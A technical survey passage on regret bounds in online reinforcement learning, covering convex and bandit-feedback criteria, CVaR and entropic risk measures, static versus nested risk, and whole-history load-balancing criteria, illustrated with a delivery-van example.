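Theorem 5.1 of a 2019 paper already covered learning with unknown transitions when the loss function changes arbitrarily. It applies to any convex criterion with bounded slopes and assumes nothing about the transitions except that they stay fixed. Moreno and colleagues nevertheless describe their algorithm as the first with near-optimal regret for changing convex criteria and unknown transitions without further assumptions about the model. They cite the 2019 paper, but list it among methods for ordinary reinforcement learning that they believe "could be generalized to CURL" (concave utility reinforcement learning).

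The 2019 theorem is also broader in one respect, because Moreno and colleagues state theirs for criteria that are a sum of separate convex functions, one for each step. The min-max criterion does not have this form, because it takes the maximum after adding up the steps. The criterion for loss with risk has it only when α = 0. Their proof seems to need only bounded slopes, so it would probably extend to both criteria.

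Their real advances are the cheaper update and the first results for a learner that sees only its score.

### When the learner sees less

Moreno and colleagues prove a bound for each of these cases:

| What the learner sees after each episode | Transitions | Criterion | Growth of total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole loss function | Unknown | Convex | √T |
| The losses along its own path | Unknown | Additive | √T |
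| Only the criterion's value | Known | Convex | T^(3/4) |
| Only the criterion's value | Unknown, but every probability is at least ε | Convex | T^(3/4) |

With only one value per episode, the learner can only estimate a slope, which it does by adding a small random change to its policy. To estimate the slope of the min-max score at p = 1/2 in the example with A and B, it flips a coin to choose between p = 0.54 and p = 0.46, which give scores of 0.478 and 0.422. It divides the score by the size of the change, 0.04, and negates the result if it chose the lower p. The estimate is either 11.95 or −10.55, which average to 0.7, the correct slope.

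Learning is slow because single estimates are very noisy. If the change to the policy has size h, playing the changed policy adds regret of order hT. The estimates have size of order 1/h, and their noise adds regret of order √T/h. The two terms are equal when h is T^(−1/4), which gives total regret of order T^(3/4). Halving the average regret then takes 16 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many at the √T rate.

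When the transitions are unknown, the learner also doesn't know which changes lead to valid occupancy measures. Moreno and colleagues deal with this by assuming that every action can lead from every state to every next state with probability at least ε. This assumption fails in the van example, because the side streets never lead to a jam. Their bound also grows like 1/√ε, and with S states, ε can be at most 1/S. When the transitions are known, they need only assume that some policy reaches each state.

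The feedback is unusual because the learner is supposed to see the criterion's value at the policy's true occupancy measure, which is an average over all the ways the episode could have gone. One van's trip provides only a single sample, but data from a large fleet following the same policy on the same day could give something close to the right value.

Regret below T^(3/4) is possible in theory. *Adversarial Bandit Optimization with Globally Bounded Perturbations to Convex Losses* (2026) lists several such results for general convex problems, including methods for smooth losses and for learners that see two values per round. The methods for smooth losses do not help with the min-max criterion, which has kinks, but a fleet could get two values per round by splitting in half and trying two policies on the same day. With one value per round, *Adversarial Bandit Convex Optimization with d^(3/2)√n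 Regret* (2026) gives the rate in its title, for n rounds in d dimensions. An MDP with 1,000 states and four actions has about 3,000 dimensions, so, ignoring constants, this bound exceeds the number of episodes until there have been about 27 billion. Moreno and colleagues regard the earlier methods with √T regret as less practical than their own, and leave a practical method with that rate for future work.

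None of these results covers min-max criteria when the learner sees only the losses along its own path. The learner would have to find the largest expected total by estimating each one from a few observations, and the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

### Criteria and policies that are not convex

The tangent inequality fails for non-convex criteria, and no substitute works for all of them. *Online Learning on Hidden-Convex Losses via Algorithmic Equivalence* (Barakat, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret for arbitrary non-convex losses, and studies losses that become convex after a change of variables. The van's expected total is an example, since it contains the product pr but is linear in the occupancy measure.

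UC-O-REPS makes this change of variables explicitly. Barakat and colleagues study a learner that doesn't know the right variables and follows the gradient in the original ones. They prove that if the change of variables satisfies a geometric condition, the learner's total regret is still of order √T, an improvement on the earlier T^(2/3). They also construct a case where the condition fails and the same method has regret proportional to T.

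Their theorem requires a one-to-one change of variables, but the map from policies to occupancy measures is not always one-to-one. If the van never takes the highway, for instance, its rule for jams has no effect on the occupancy measure. The theorem therefore does not show that a learner can safely follow the gradient in policy space.

This matters for large systems, which usually adjust the parameters of a neural network rather than occupancy measures. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that the relation between these parameters and occupancy measures is highly non-convex, so results from online convex optimisation need not apply. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that, with a known model and a small state space, optimises the occupancy measure directly and converges to a global solution. In general, the method is guaranteed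 only to reach a point where small changes bring no improvement.

### Larger and less stable environments

Both bounds for learners that see the whole loss function grow with the number of states, so they are of little use when there are millions. The 2026 paper on linear function approximation describes states and actions by a limited number of known features and assumes that the transition probabilities are linear in them. It uses the same tangent argument, with exploration bonuses. Its learner needs on the order of 1/ε² episodes, as with √T regret, to come within ε of the best score, up to an additional error that depends on the class of policies. The number of episodes depends on the number of features instead of the number of states.

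The paper assumes a fixed, smooth criterion whose slopes each depend on only a few entries of the occupancy measure. The min-max criterion violates the last two assumptions because it has kinks and each of its slopes depends on the totals for the whole episode.

UC-O-REPS also relies on fixed transitions, which give the comparator a single occupancy measure. In their work on partially adversarial transitions, Schlisselberg and colleagues allow transitions to change arbitrarily at m steps of each episode. They use a "conditioned" occupancy measure, which gives the probability of the rest of the path given what happened at those steps. This conditional probability stays the same from one episode to the next, so the learner can optimise it.

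If the m unstable steps are consecutive and the learner knows which they are, the bound on total regret is of order L√((S|A|)^(m+1) T), up to logarithmic factors, even against policies with memory. Each unstable step therefore multiplies the bound by √(S|A|), which is 20 for 100 states and four actions. If the learner doesn't know which steps are unstable, the bound grows like T^(2/3). Expected losses are linear in the conditioned measure, so the min-max criterion would be convex in it, but Schlisselberg and colleagues prove their bounds only for summed losses.

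## Risk measures of an episode's random total loss

Convex criteria cannot distinguish a policy whose losses offset each other within an episode from one whose losses pile up on the same bad day. A risk measure of the episode total can. Write Z(π) for the random total loss of an episode under policy π, and ρ for the risk measure, which turns the distribution of Z(π) into a single number. The total regret over T episodes is

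R_T = Σ_t [ ρ(Z(π_t)) − min_π ρ(Z(π)) ].

The minimum is over all policies, including those with memory. Research on this kind of regret assumes that the transitions and the distribution of losses are the same in every episode, so the comparator's score is constant. Most of this research maximises rewards, so its signs are reversed here.

Each score is computed from the true distribution of Z(π_t), not from the loss that occurred. A van that takes a risky route therefore adds to its regret even if its loss that day is low. The learner never observes its score, because each episode gives only one draw from the distribution. This regret sums the scores over episodes, so it differs from the risk of the whole sequence of losses.

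### Conditional value at risk

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level τ is the mean loss over the worst fraction τ of outcomes. With the original losses, a van that takes the highway and turns off in a jam has a total of 0.3 with probability 3/4 and 0.6 with probability 1/4. For τ = 1/2, the worst half of its trips includes all the trips with a jam and a third of the others, so its CVaR is 0.45. If it stays in the jam, the total on those trips is 1.0 and the CVaR is 0.65. This is higher than the 0.6 of the side streets, although the expected total, 0.475, is lower.

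At τ = 1, CVaR is the expected total. As τ approaches zero it becomes the largest total that can occur, which is Heger's minimax criterion. (Some authors use the level for the fraction they leave out, so that their 0.95 is τ = 0.05.)

CVaR can also be written as a minimum over a threshold b:

CVaR(Z) = min_b { b + E[max(Z − b, 0)] / τ }.

The threshold b is like money set aside before the trip. Any loss above b is charged at 1/τ times its amount, and unused money is not returned. For the van that turns off in jams, with τ = 1/2 and b = 0.3, the loss exceeds b by 0.3 in a quarter of trips. The average excess is therefore 0.075, and the score is 0.3 + 2 × 0.075 = 0.45. The score is lowest when b is the total loss that separates the worst fraction τ of trips from the rest.

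For a fixed b, the expression in braces is linear in the distribution of Z. A minimum of linear functions is concave, so mixing policies cannot improve the score. Suppose one policy always has a total loss of 0 and another always has 1. At τ = 1/2, a coin flip between them has a CVaR of 1, while the average of their CVaRs is 1/2. The tangent argument behind UC-O-REPS therefore fails, as it does with variance.

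### Entropic risk and certainty equivalents

Entropic risk replaces the cut-off with a smooth weighting that grows exponentially with the loss:

ρ(Z) = (1/β) log E[exp(βZ)], with β > 0.

For small β, entropic risk is roughly the mean of the total loss plus β/2 times its variance. For a fair gamble between losses of 0 and 1, entropic risk is 0.62 with β = 1 and 0.93 with β = 10. As β grows, it approaches the largest possible loss.

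Both measures are optimized certainty equivalents. A certainty equivalent is the sure loss that a decision-maker finds exactly as bad as a given gamble, and the optimized kind has the form

ρ(Z) = min_b { b + E[φ(Z − b)] },

where φ is a convex, non-decreasing function with φ(0) = 0 and a slope of 1 at zero (at a kink, 1 must lie between the slopes on either side). Xu, Gao and He (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, list the main cases, which look like this for losses:

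| Risk measure | φ(z) |
|---|---|
| Expected total | z |
| CVaR at level τ | max(z, 0)/τ |
| Entropic risk | (exp(βz) − 1)/β |
| Mean with variance penalty | z + λz², but constant for z below −1/(2λ) |

The certainty equivalent in the last row equals the mean total plus λ times the variance only if no total falls more than 1/(2λ) below the mean. For the van that always takes the lower-loss of its two roads, with λ = 4, the certainty equivalent is 0.9375, while the mean plus λ times the variance is 1.5. The flat part of φ corrects the same flaw as the criterion of Cacciamani and colleagues.

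### Why Bellman's recursion fails

Suppose a trip begins with a loss of 0 or 2, each with probability 1/2. The van then chooses between a sure loss of 0.6 and an equal chance of losing 0 or 1. The designer uses CVaR with τ = 1/2.

For the last step alone, the sure loss has a CVaR of 0.6 and the gamble has a CVaR of 1, so a recursion that works backwards from the last step would always choose the sure loss. The total loss is then either 0.6 or 2.6, and the CVaR of the whole trip is 2.6. If the van instead gambles after a first loss of 2, the worse half of trips have total losses of 2 or 3, and the CVaR falls to 2.5.

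After a loss of 2, the van is already certain to be in the worst half. All its remaining outcomes count towards the score, so only their mean matters, and the gamble's mean loss of 0.5 is better than 0.6. After a first loss of 0, neither choice can bring the total up to 2, so the score is the same either way. The amount already lost has changed which action is best, so the sunk-loss argument fails.

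Economists call such a criterion time-inconsistent. At the depot, the designer wants the van to gamble after a loss of 2, but a designer who reapplied CVaR after that loss would prefer the sure loss. Regret is the learner's shortfall against the plan made at the depot. A learner that re-plans this way mid-trip therefore has a regret of 0.1 in every episode, even if it knows the environment perfectly.

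In this example, a van with no memory could also score 2.5 by always gambling. With higher stakes, the best score requires memory. If the choice is between a sure loss of 2.5 and a fair gamble on losing 0 or 4, the best memoryless policy always takes the sure loss and scores 4.5, while taking the sure loss after a loss of 0 and the gamble after a loss of 2 scores 4.25.

Entropic risk escapes the problem. The exponential of a sum is a product, so a past loss of c multiplies E[exp(βZ)] by exp(βc) for every action and cannot change their order. With β = 1, the gamble on 0 or 1 is worth 0.62 after any first loss, and the sure 0.6 is always slightly better. The recursion is

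V(x) = min_a { ℓ(x,a) + (1/β) log Σ_x′ P(x′|x,a) exp(βV(x′)) }.

According to Su (2025), in *Efficient Algorithms for Mitigating Uncertainty and Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, entropic risk is the only risk measure depending on the distribution alone for which such a step-by-step calculation gives the right answer. (This counts the expected total and the worst outcome as its two limiting cases.)

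### Adding the loss so far to the state

For CVaR, the repair is to treat what remains of the threshold as part of the state. Let b now stand for the money left. It starts at some chosen value, and each loss reduces it. The smallest expected excess from state x onwards satisfies

V(x, b) = min_a E[ V(x′, b − ℓ) ], with V = max(−b, 0) once the episode is over.

This is an ordinary additive problem in a larger MDP, because the only loss is the excess incurred at the end. The best possible CVaR is the minimum of b + V(start, b)/τ over starting values b. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott introduced this method in 2011. It works because CVaR is itself a minimum over b, and the minimisations over b and over policies can be done in either order.

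In the example with first losses of 0 and 2, if b starts at 2, the van has 2 left after a first loss of 0, and no excess is possible. After a first loss of 2 it has nothing left, so the expected excess is 0.6 for the sure loss and 0.5 for the gamble. The recursion therefore selects the gamble, which makes the expected excess over the whole trip 0.25 and the CVaR 2 + 2 × 0.25 = 2.5.

In *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Bastani, Ma and colleagues prove that a policy needs to remember only the loss so far, for every risk measure that is a weighted average of the quantiles of the total loss. Their proof takes any policy with memory and averages its action probabilities over the histories that share a state and a running total, which leaves the distribution of the total unchanged. The realised min-max criterion can require much more memory, because the learner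 must track every loss function.

The running total is continuous, so exact planning would need infinitely many states. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, round each reward to a multiple of a small number η. If episode totals lie between 0 and 1, rounding adds at most TLη/τ to the total regret. Setting η = 1/√T makes this bound L√T/τ, and the total computing time then grows as T². The search for the best b must also try every value on the grid, because the minimum score over policies can have several local optima in b. The score is convex in b for a fixed policy, but the best policy changes with b.

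Variance has a similar form, with a squared deviation in place of the excess. Han, Liu and Yu (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning Based on Convex Scoring Functions*, extend the method to a wide class of measures that are minima over an auxiliary variable, including the mean absolute deviation from the median. They use neural networks to choose actions and estimate values, and apply the method to a simulated trading problem. Their theorems bound approximation errors, not regret.

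Their class also includes entropic value at risk, which for losses is the minimum over β of entropic risk plus log(1/τ)/β. For each β, the ordinary entropic recursion finds the best policy without keeping a running total of the losses. Su recommends this measure as a substitute for CVaR, which it approximates closely at the same level.

### Static and nested risk

Another way to restore the recursion is to change the criterion. Static risk applies the measure once, to the episode total. Nested risk applies it at every step, to the value of the next state:

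V(x) = min_a { ℓ(x,a) + ρ(V(x′)) }.

Suppose an episode consists of two independent losses, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and τ = 1/2. The expected total is 1. The worst half of outcomes contains the total of 2, which has probability 1/4, and half of the cases with a total of 1, so the static CVaR is 1.5. The nested CVaR is calculated backward from the second loss, which has a CVaR of 1. The value after the first step is therefore 1 whatever the first loss was, and the CVaR of the first loss plus 1 is 2, the worst possible total.

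The difference grows with the length of the episode. With 20 such losses, the expected total is 10 and the static CVaR is about 11.8, but the nested CVaR is 20, a total that occurs about once in a million episodes. Su points out that nested CVaR can be infinite when an episode has no fixed length. If each step has a loss of 1 and the episode ends after each step with probability 1/2, the expected total is 2 and the static CVaR is 3. The nested CVaR is infinite because it is computed as if the episode continued after every step.

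Robust MDPs help explain the gap between static and nested CVaR. CVaR is the worst expected total when an opponent may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/τ, as long as the probabilities still sum to one. For static CVaR, this limit applies once to the whole episode. For nested CVaR, it applies separately at each step, so the opponent can multiply the probability of a path by up to (1/τ)^L. In the example with two losses, the opponent raises the probability of a total of 2 from 1/4 to 1/2 in the static case and to 1 in the nested case. The nested version is a robust MDP with a rectangular uncertainty set, which is why it has a Bellman recursion.

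Nested risk makes planning easy. Xu and colleagues note that some memoryless policy is always optimal, and a designer who reapplies the criterion halfway through an episode will not want to change the plan. It suits a designer who wants caution at every step, such as the manager of a fund whose investors can withdraw after any bad month. But Su objects that nested CVaR approximates static CVaR poorly and is hard to interpret. A level of 5% applied at each of ten steps does not correspond to any fixed percentage of bad episodes.

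Static CVaR is the right criterion when the goal concerns the total loss, as it does for a firm that wants to limit its losses on the worst 5% of days. Optimising nested CVaR instead can cause permanent regret. In the example with first losses of 0 and 2, the best policy under nested CVaR always takes the sure loss of 0.6 and has a static regret of 0.1 per episode. The static and nested versions of entropic risk are equal, so the designer does not have to choose between them.

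### Regret under entropic risk

Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first regret bounds for entropic risk with unknown transitions. The losses at each step lie between 0 and 1. Their main algorithm has total regret over T episodes of order

((exp(3βL²) − 1)/β) S√(|A|T),

up to logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states at each step. They also proved that every learner has regret of at least order ((exp(βL/2) − 1)/β)√(LT) in some MDP when T and L are large. The √T rate therefore survives, but its constant grows exponentially with both the episode length and the aversion to risk.

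This growth comes from rare events, not from the scale of entropic risk, which always lies between 0 and L. Suppose β = 1 and L = 10. One route always has a total loss of 0, and another has a total loss of 10 once in about 22,000 trips and 0 otherwise. Their expected totals differ by less than 0.0005, but the second route's entropic risk is 0.69, because exp(10) is about 22,000 and cancels the small probability. The learner must drive the second route thousands of times before it is likely to see any difference.

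The 2020 upper bound was still far too large. With β = 1 and L = 10, exp(3βL²) has 131 digits, while exp(βL/2) is about 148. The excess came from the proof, which followed the standard analysis and tracked errors in V itself. The logarithm and exponential in the recursion can multiply an error by exp(βL) at each step, which compounds to exp(βL²) over L steps.

Fei, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, removed this factor by tracking errors in exp(βV). Taking the exponential of both sides of the recursion gives

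exp(βV(x)) = exp(βℓ(x,a)) Σ_x′ P(x′|x,a) exp(βV(x′))

for the best action a. Each step now multiplies the error only by exp(βℓ). Over an episode these factors multiply to exp(β × total loss), which is at most exp(βL).

The exploration bonus had to change too. Late in an episode only a few losses remain, so exp(βV) can vary less and the learner needs a smaller bonus. The 2020 algorithm used the same multiplier, exp(βL) − 1, at every step. The new one uses exp(β(L − h + 1)) − 1 at step h. Early errors have a large bonus and little magnification, and late errors have the opposite, so their product stays near exp(βL). With the old bonus it could reach exp(2βL). The total regret is of order

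((exp(βL) − 1)/(βL)) L²S√(|A|T).

For β = 1 and L = 10, the first factor is about 2,200. The gap between exp(βL) here and exp(βL/2) in the lower bound is still exponential, but the exponent no longer contains L².

A smaller regret bound does not guarantee better performance in practice. When Xu and colleagues apply their algorithm for general certainty equivalents to entropic risk, its bound still has a factor of exp(βL²/4), yet it could outperform the 2021 algorithms on randomly generated MDPs.

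### Regret under static CVaR

Bastani and colleagues proved the first regret bound for static CVaR, and Wang, Kallus and Sun improved it. Chen's *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (August 2026) closed most of the remaining gap. The table gives the main term of total regret, without constants and logarithms, when episode totals lie between 0 and 1. S is the number of states, and the transitions are the same at every step.

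| Result | Condition on the episode totals | Growth of total regret |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Any distribution | √(S³\|A\|LT)/τ |
| Wang, Kallus and Sun | Any distribution | √(S\|A\|T)/τ |
| Wang, Kallus and Sun | Density bounded away from zero | √(S\|A\|T/τ) |
| Chen | Any distribution | √(S\|A\|T/τ) |
| Lower bound of Wang, Kallus and Sun | Hardest case | √(S\|A\|T/τ) |

The lower bound shows why small τ makes learning harder. Suppose τ = 0.01, and one route has a loss of 1 on 1% of trips, while another has a loss of 1 on 0.9% of trips. All other trips have no loss. The mean loss over the worst 1% of trips is 1 on the first route and 0.9 on the second, a gap of 0.1. To detect this gap, the learner must distinguish a loss frequency of 1% from one of 0.9%, which takes on the order of 10,000 trips. Detecting a gap of 0.1 in expected loss would take on the order of 100.

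In general, a gap of Δ in CVaR takes about 1/(τΔ²) episodes to detect, because only a fraction τ of the episodes contain information about the tail. Over T episodes, the learner cannot reliably detect gaps smaller than about 1/√(τT), and a gap of that size in every episode adds up to a regret of about √(T/τ). Reducing τ from 1 to 0.01 therefore multiplies regret by 10 and the number of episodes needed for a given average regret by 100. If regret grew like 1/τ instead, the number of episodes needed would rise by a factor of 10,000.

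In their proof, Bastani and colleagues estimate the whole distribution of the total reward. They write the risk measure as an integral of G(F(x)), where F(x) is the probability that the total reward is at most x and G sets the weight of each quantile. An error in F changes the risk measure by at most that error times the steepest slope of G, which is 1/τ for CVaR. This argument does not cover value at risk, the single quantile at the edge of the tail, because its G jumps and so has no finite steepest slope. To explore, their algorithm assumes that uncertain transitions may lead to a state with the highest possible reward at every step.

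Wang, Kallus and Sun use the larger MDP directly. Before each episode, their algorithm CVaR-UCBVI

1. estimates the transitions from past visits,
2. works backwards through states and remaining thresholds, subtracting a bonus from the expected excess so that the estimate is optimistic,
3. chooses the starting threshold b with the best estimated CVaR, and
4. drives the corresponding policy, reducing b after each loss.

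The learner knows the distribution of losses in each state but not the transitions. Because the threshold b changes in a known way, the learner does not need to visit every combination of state and threshold, and the regret bound does not depend on b even though b is added to the state.

The regret of an episode is at most 1/τ times the gap between the true expected excess of the learner's policy and its optimistic estimate. The sum of these gaps depends on the variance of the excess. If all we know is that this variance is at most 1, the sum is of order √(S|A|T), and dividing by τ gives the general bound, √(S|A|T)/τ. But if b is the correct quantile, the excess is positive in at most a fraction τ of episodes, so its variance is at most τ. The sum is then of order √(τS|A|T), and dividing by τ gives √(S|A|T/τ).

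To show that the learner's b is close to the right quantile, they assumed that under every policy the total has a density above some positive minimum. This strong assumption fails for every MDP with finitely many states and fixed losses, including the van's, because the total then takes only finitely many values. It also fails in the MDPs behind their lower bound, so the matching upper and lower bounds applied to different problems. Without such an assumption, finding a quantile can be impossible. If a fair coin has outcomes 0 and 1, the sample median of an odd number of flips is equally likely to be 0 or 1, however many flips there are.

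Chen removes the assumption without changing the algorithm. The learner could always choose b = 1, the largest possible total, for an excess of zero and a score of 1. The b that it actually chooses must look at least as good, so

b + (estimated expected excess)/τ ≤ 1,

and the estimated excess is at most τ. The true expected excess is then at most τ plus the estimation error. Since the excess lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most its expected value. The proof therefore needs only a small excess and never has to locate the quantile.

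The other terms in Chen's bound, of order (S|A|L T^(1/4) + S²|A|L)/τ, still grow like 1/τ and can exceed the main term for many episodes. With τ = 0.05, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the main term becomes the largest after about 410,000 episodes for the van, but only after 640 billion in an MDP with 100 states, four actions and ten steps. Closing the gap for smaller T, or for a τ that shrinks as T grows, remains an open problem.

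The reduction by Wang and colleagues, which gave the regret bound for a variance penalty, covers static certainty equivalents in general. It runs an optimistic learner for expected rewards in the larger MDP, and its regret bound again contains the maximum size of the transformed reward. When totals are at most 1, this maximum is 1/τ for CVaR and (exp(β) − 1)/β for entropic risk. It measures how strongly each criterion magnifies estimation errors. For CVaR, however, it gives a rate of 1/τ, and the sharper 1/√τ bound in the same work again assumed a density. Chen shows that the comparison with b = 1 makes that assumption unnecessary here too, provided the learner's own regret bound shrinks with the variance of the excess.

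### Regret under nested risk

Xu and colleagues prove regret bounds for nested certainty equivalents, with losses between 0 and 1 at each step. Their algorithm uses the nested recursion with estimated transitions and a bonus that depends on φ, so that a more risk-averse criterion leads to more exploration. For nested CVaR with τ below about 0.38, total regret over T episodes is at most of order

S√(|A|T) / τ^((L+1)/2).

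With τ = 0.1 and L = 10, the factor from τ is about 316,000, whereas under static CVaR it would be about 3 in the main term. The bound improves on a 2022 result by Du and colleagues by a factor of L². Xu and colleagues also give the first regret bound for a nested mean-variance criterion, where the factor (1 + 2λL)^((L−1)/2) grows faster than exponentially with L.

The proof replaces the certainty equivalent with a tangent, much as UC-O-REPS does, but one step at a time. Each tangent is an expected value under altered transition probabilities. For CVaR, these probabilities can be up to 1/τ times the true ones, so an error that the learner meets once in a thousand episodes may carry a much larger weight. These ratios multiply over an episode, and their product can reach about τ^(−L). Averaging over episodes with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality leaves the square root of this product in the bound.

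Their lower bound is only of order L√(SL|A|T/τ), which does not grow exponentially in L. They leave open how much the gap between the two bounds can be narrowed, but the row of junctions from the discussion of robust MDPs shows that much of the exponential growth is unavoidable. With τ = 1/2, nested CVaR puts all the weight on the case where all 20 coin flips send the van on to the river, so the score depends only on which crossing the van would take there. If the learner must find out from experience which crossing is better, its worst-case regret for large T is at least of order √(2²⁰T), or about 1,000√T.

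Static CVaR at the same level gives the river almost no weight, because the van reaches it on so few trips. The great difficulty of learning under nested CVaR therefore comes from the criterion, and better algorithms can remove only part of it.

### Risk in the learning process

In October 2026, Bongole, Zamani and colleagues studied "Bayesian CVaR regret", which has a similar name but a different meaning, in *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes*. The learner faces an MDP drawn from a prior distribution and runs for T episodes. They calculate its total regret under the standard criterion, total expected loss. This regret is random because it depends on which MDP was drawn and on what the learner happened to observe. They take its CVaR and look for the prior that makes the best achievable value as large as possible.

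A learner that always drives the route with the lowest expected loss has zero regret in this sense, even if that route produces a disastrous total loss one day in a hundred. CVaR here protects against an unlucky course of learning, but not against variation in the trips themselves.

The dependence on τ is also much weaker. For the worst fraction τ of learning runs, the upper bound is of order L√(S|A|T) log(1/τ) when T is large. The lower bound, which uses a family of three-state MDPs, is of order L√(|A|T log(1/τ)) when τ is below 1/4 and T is large enough. When τ falls from 0.1 to 0.001, log(1/τ) triples, while the factor 1/√τ for static CVaR grows tenfold.

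The upper bound comes from an existing algorithm whose regret stays below a known limit except with probability δ. That limit depends on δ only through log(1/δ). Regret cannot exceed TL, so with δ = τ/(TL), the runs that exceed the limit add at most 1 to the CVaR. The algorithm requires neither the prior nor risk-averse policies. The lower bound does not grow with the number of states S, so it is still unknown how the best achievable value depends on S.

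Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, apply CVaR to another source of uncertainty, the learner's beliefs about the environment. Their learner gives extra weight to the possible environments in which a policy would do badly. Su gives the example of an automated taxi that at first doesn't know which roads are busy and also faces random delays at traffic lights. Experience removes the first kind of uncertainty but not the second. Wang and Zhou's criterion covers only the first kind, so their learner becomes less cautious with experience, roughly in proportion to 1/√N after N observations. It can therefore have sublinear regret under the ordinary expected criterion. A learner that minimises the CVaR of the episode total has to stay cautious about the traffic lights even when it knows the city perfectly.

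## Worst-case criteria on the whole history of losses

Suppose that policy A always has losses of (1, 0) on two loss functions and policy B always has losses of (0, 1). A learner that alternates between them has a maximum loss of 1 in every episode, and these maxima sum to T over T episodes. But the total for each loss function is only T/2, so taking the maximum once, at the end of the run, gives T/2. The best fixed policy mixes A and B equally and scores T/2 under both criteria. Alternating therefore has a total regret of T/2 when the maximum is taken in every episode and zero when it is taken at the end.

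The second criterion is a whole-history criterion. If v_t(π) is the list of expected episode totals of policy π in episode t, the total regret is

R_T = C( Σ_t v_t(π_t) ) − min_π C( Σ_t v_t(π) ).

The sum is now inside C, whereas in Rosenberg and Mansour's regret it is outside. With many episodes, applying C to expected or actual losses makes little difference, because good and bad luck largely cancel in the totals before C is applied.

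A whole-history criterion suits losses that build up on the same machine or people, such as wear on two engines or a year's delays in two districts. The per-episode criterion is better when each episode affects different people. For example, a short queue tomorrow doesn't help today's patients. It's also better when a good episode should not cancel a bad one, as with many safety limits.

If the losses are the same in every episode, a regret bound for the per-episode min-max criterion also holds for the whole-history one. The comparator's score is the same under both, and taking the maximum after summing the losses, rather than in each episode, cannot raise the learner's score. If the losses change between episodes, the bound may not carry over, because the comparator's score can fall too. In the earlier example of two routes, always driving route 2 had zero regret under the per-episode criterion.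 Over ten episodes, however, route 1 delays each district by a total of 5 and route 2 by a total of 6, so always driving route 2 has a whole-history regret of 1.

### Sharing work among machines

In 2009, Even-Dar, Kleinberg and colleagues, in *Online Learning for Global Cost Functions*, studied a version of this problem without states. In each of T rounds, a learner divides a job among k machines. It then sees the loss, between 0 and 1, that the whole job would have caused on each machine. A machine that receives a third of the job adds a third of that loss to its load. (If jobs cannot be divided, the learner can assign each one at random with the same probabilities, which adds at most order √(log k/T) to the average regret.)

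The criterion C applies to the k average loads at the end. It can be the largest load, which schedulers call the makespan, or another norm, such as the square root of the sum of squares. The comparator is the best fixed split of the work, so

average regret = C(learner's average loads) − min_α C( α(1)L(1), …, α(k)L(k) ),

where L(i) is the average loss of machine i and α(i) is its share of each job. For norms, total regret is T times this.

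In one of the paper's examples, the losses are (2, 1) in every round. (Halving them to fit the range would halve the loads but leave the best split unchanged.) Minimising the sum of the loads sends everything to the second machine, which then has a load of 1 per round. The split (1/3, 2/3) gives both machines a load of 2/3, which is the lowest possible makespan. In general, the best split gives each machine a share in inverse proportion to its average loss L(i), and the makespan is 1/(1/L(1) + … + 1/L(k)).

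The standard analysis relies on regret being a sum over episodes. Under a worst-case criterion on the whole history of losses, a single round has no regret of its own, because whether giving the first machine more work in that round was a mistake depends on its load in all the other rounds. The sunk-loss argument now fails across the whole run instead of within an episode.

### Steering towards a target set

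Even-Dar and colleagues use approachability, a theory that David Blackwell introduced in 1956 for repeated games in which each round produces a list of numbers. The question is whether a player can force the average list towards a given target set, whatever the opponent does. In this case the list contains the learner's k loads and the k full losses. Let x be the average loads, y the average losses and C*(y) the score of the best fixed split for y. The target set is

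S = { (x, y) : C(x) ≤ C*(y) }.

The learner has no regret exactly when its averages are in S.

Blackwell proved that the player can succeed with a closed convex target set if it would have a good reply to any mixture of the opponent's moves when it knew that mixture in advance. The load-balancing problem meets this condition because a learner that knew the average losses y could play the best fixed split for y. The theorem then gives a strategy for a learner that does not know y.

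S is convex if C is convex and C* is concave. To see this, take two points (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) in S and the point halfway between them. Then

C(halfway x) ≤ average of C(x₁) and C(x₂) ≤ average of C*(y₁) and C*(y₂) ≤ C*(halfway y).

The first step uses the convexity of C, the second holds because both points are in S, and the third uses the concavity of C*. For the makespan, concavity means that the comparator does no better on average with one fixed split for two periods than with a separate split for each. If the losses are always (1, 0) or always (0, 1), the best split puts everything on the machine with zero loss and scores 0. If each pattern occurs half the time, the best fixed split is even and its average score is 1/4.

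In each round, the learner finds the point of S nearest to its current averages and draws a plane through that point, perpendicular to the line joining the two. It then chooses a split that puts the new round's list on the plane or on its far side, whatever the losses turn out to be. The new list can then move the averages parallel to the plane but not directly away from S, so the squared distance to S, measured in totals rather than averages, grows by at most order k per round. After T rounds the distance is at most of order √(kT), or √(k/T) for the averages. C and C* change at most in proportion to any change in the averages, so the average regret is also of order √(k/T). The drawback is that the time needed to find the nearest point to within ε seems to grow like (1/ε)^k.

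### A simple rule for two machines

For the makespan, Even-Dar and colleagues have a much simpler method. With two machines, the first machine's share p starts at 1/2, and after each round

new p = p + (load just added to machine 2 − load just added to machine 1)/√T.

If the losses are (1, 0.5) in each of 100 rounds, p goes from 0.5 to 0.475 to 0.454 and settles at 1/3, which is the best split. The final loads are 34.4 and 32.8, while the comparator's are both 33.3, so the total regret is about 1.1.

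The proof groups rounds by p, the share in use. Suppose that p ends where it began. Every rise through the range from 0.30 to 0.31, for example, then has a matching fall, so the rounds in that range add equal loads to both machines. The best split for those rounds would also produce equal loads, and since p hardly changed within the range, the learner was using almost that split. The regret in each group is therefore small. The regret for the whole run is at most the sum over groups, because combining groups can only help the learner and hurt the comparator. If p ends elsewhere, the regret increases only a little, since the final loads can differ by at most √T/2.

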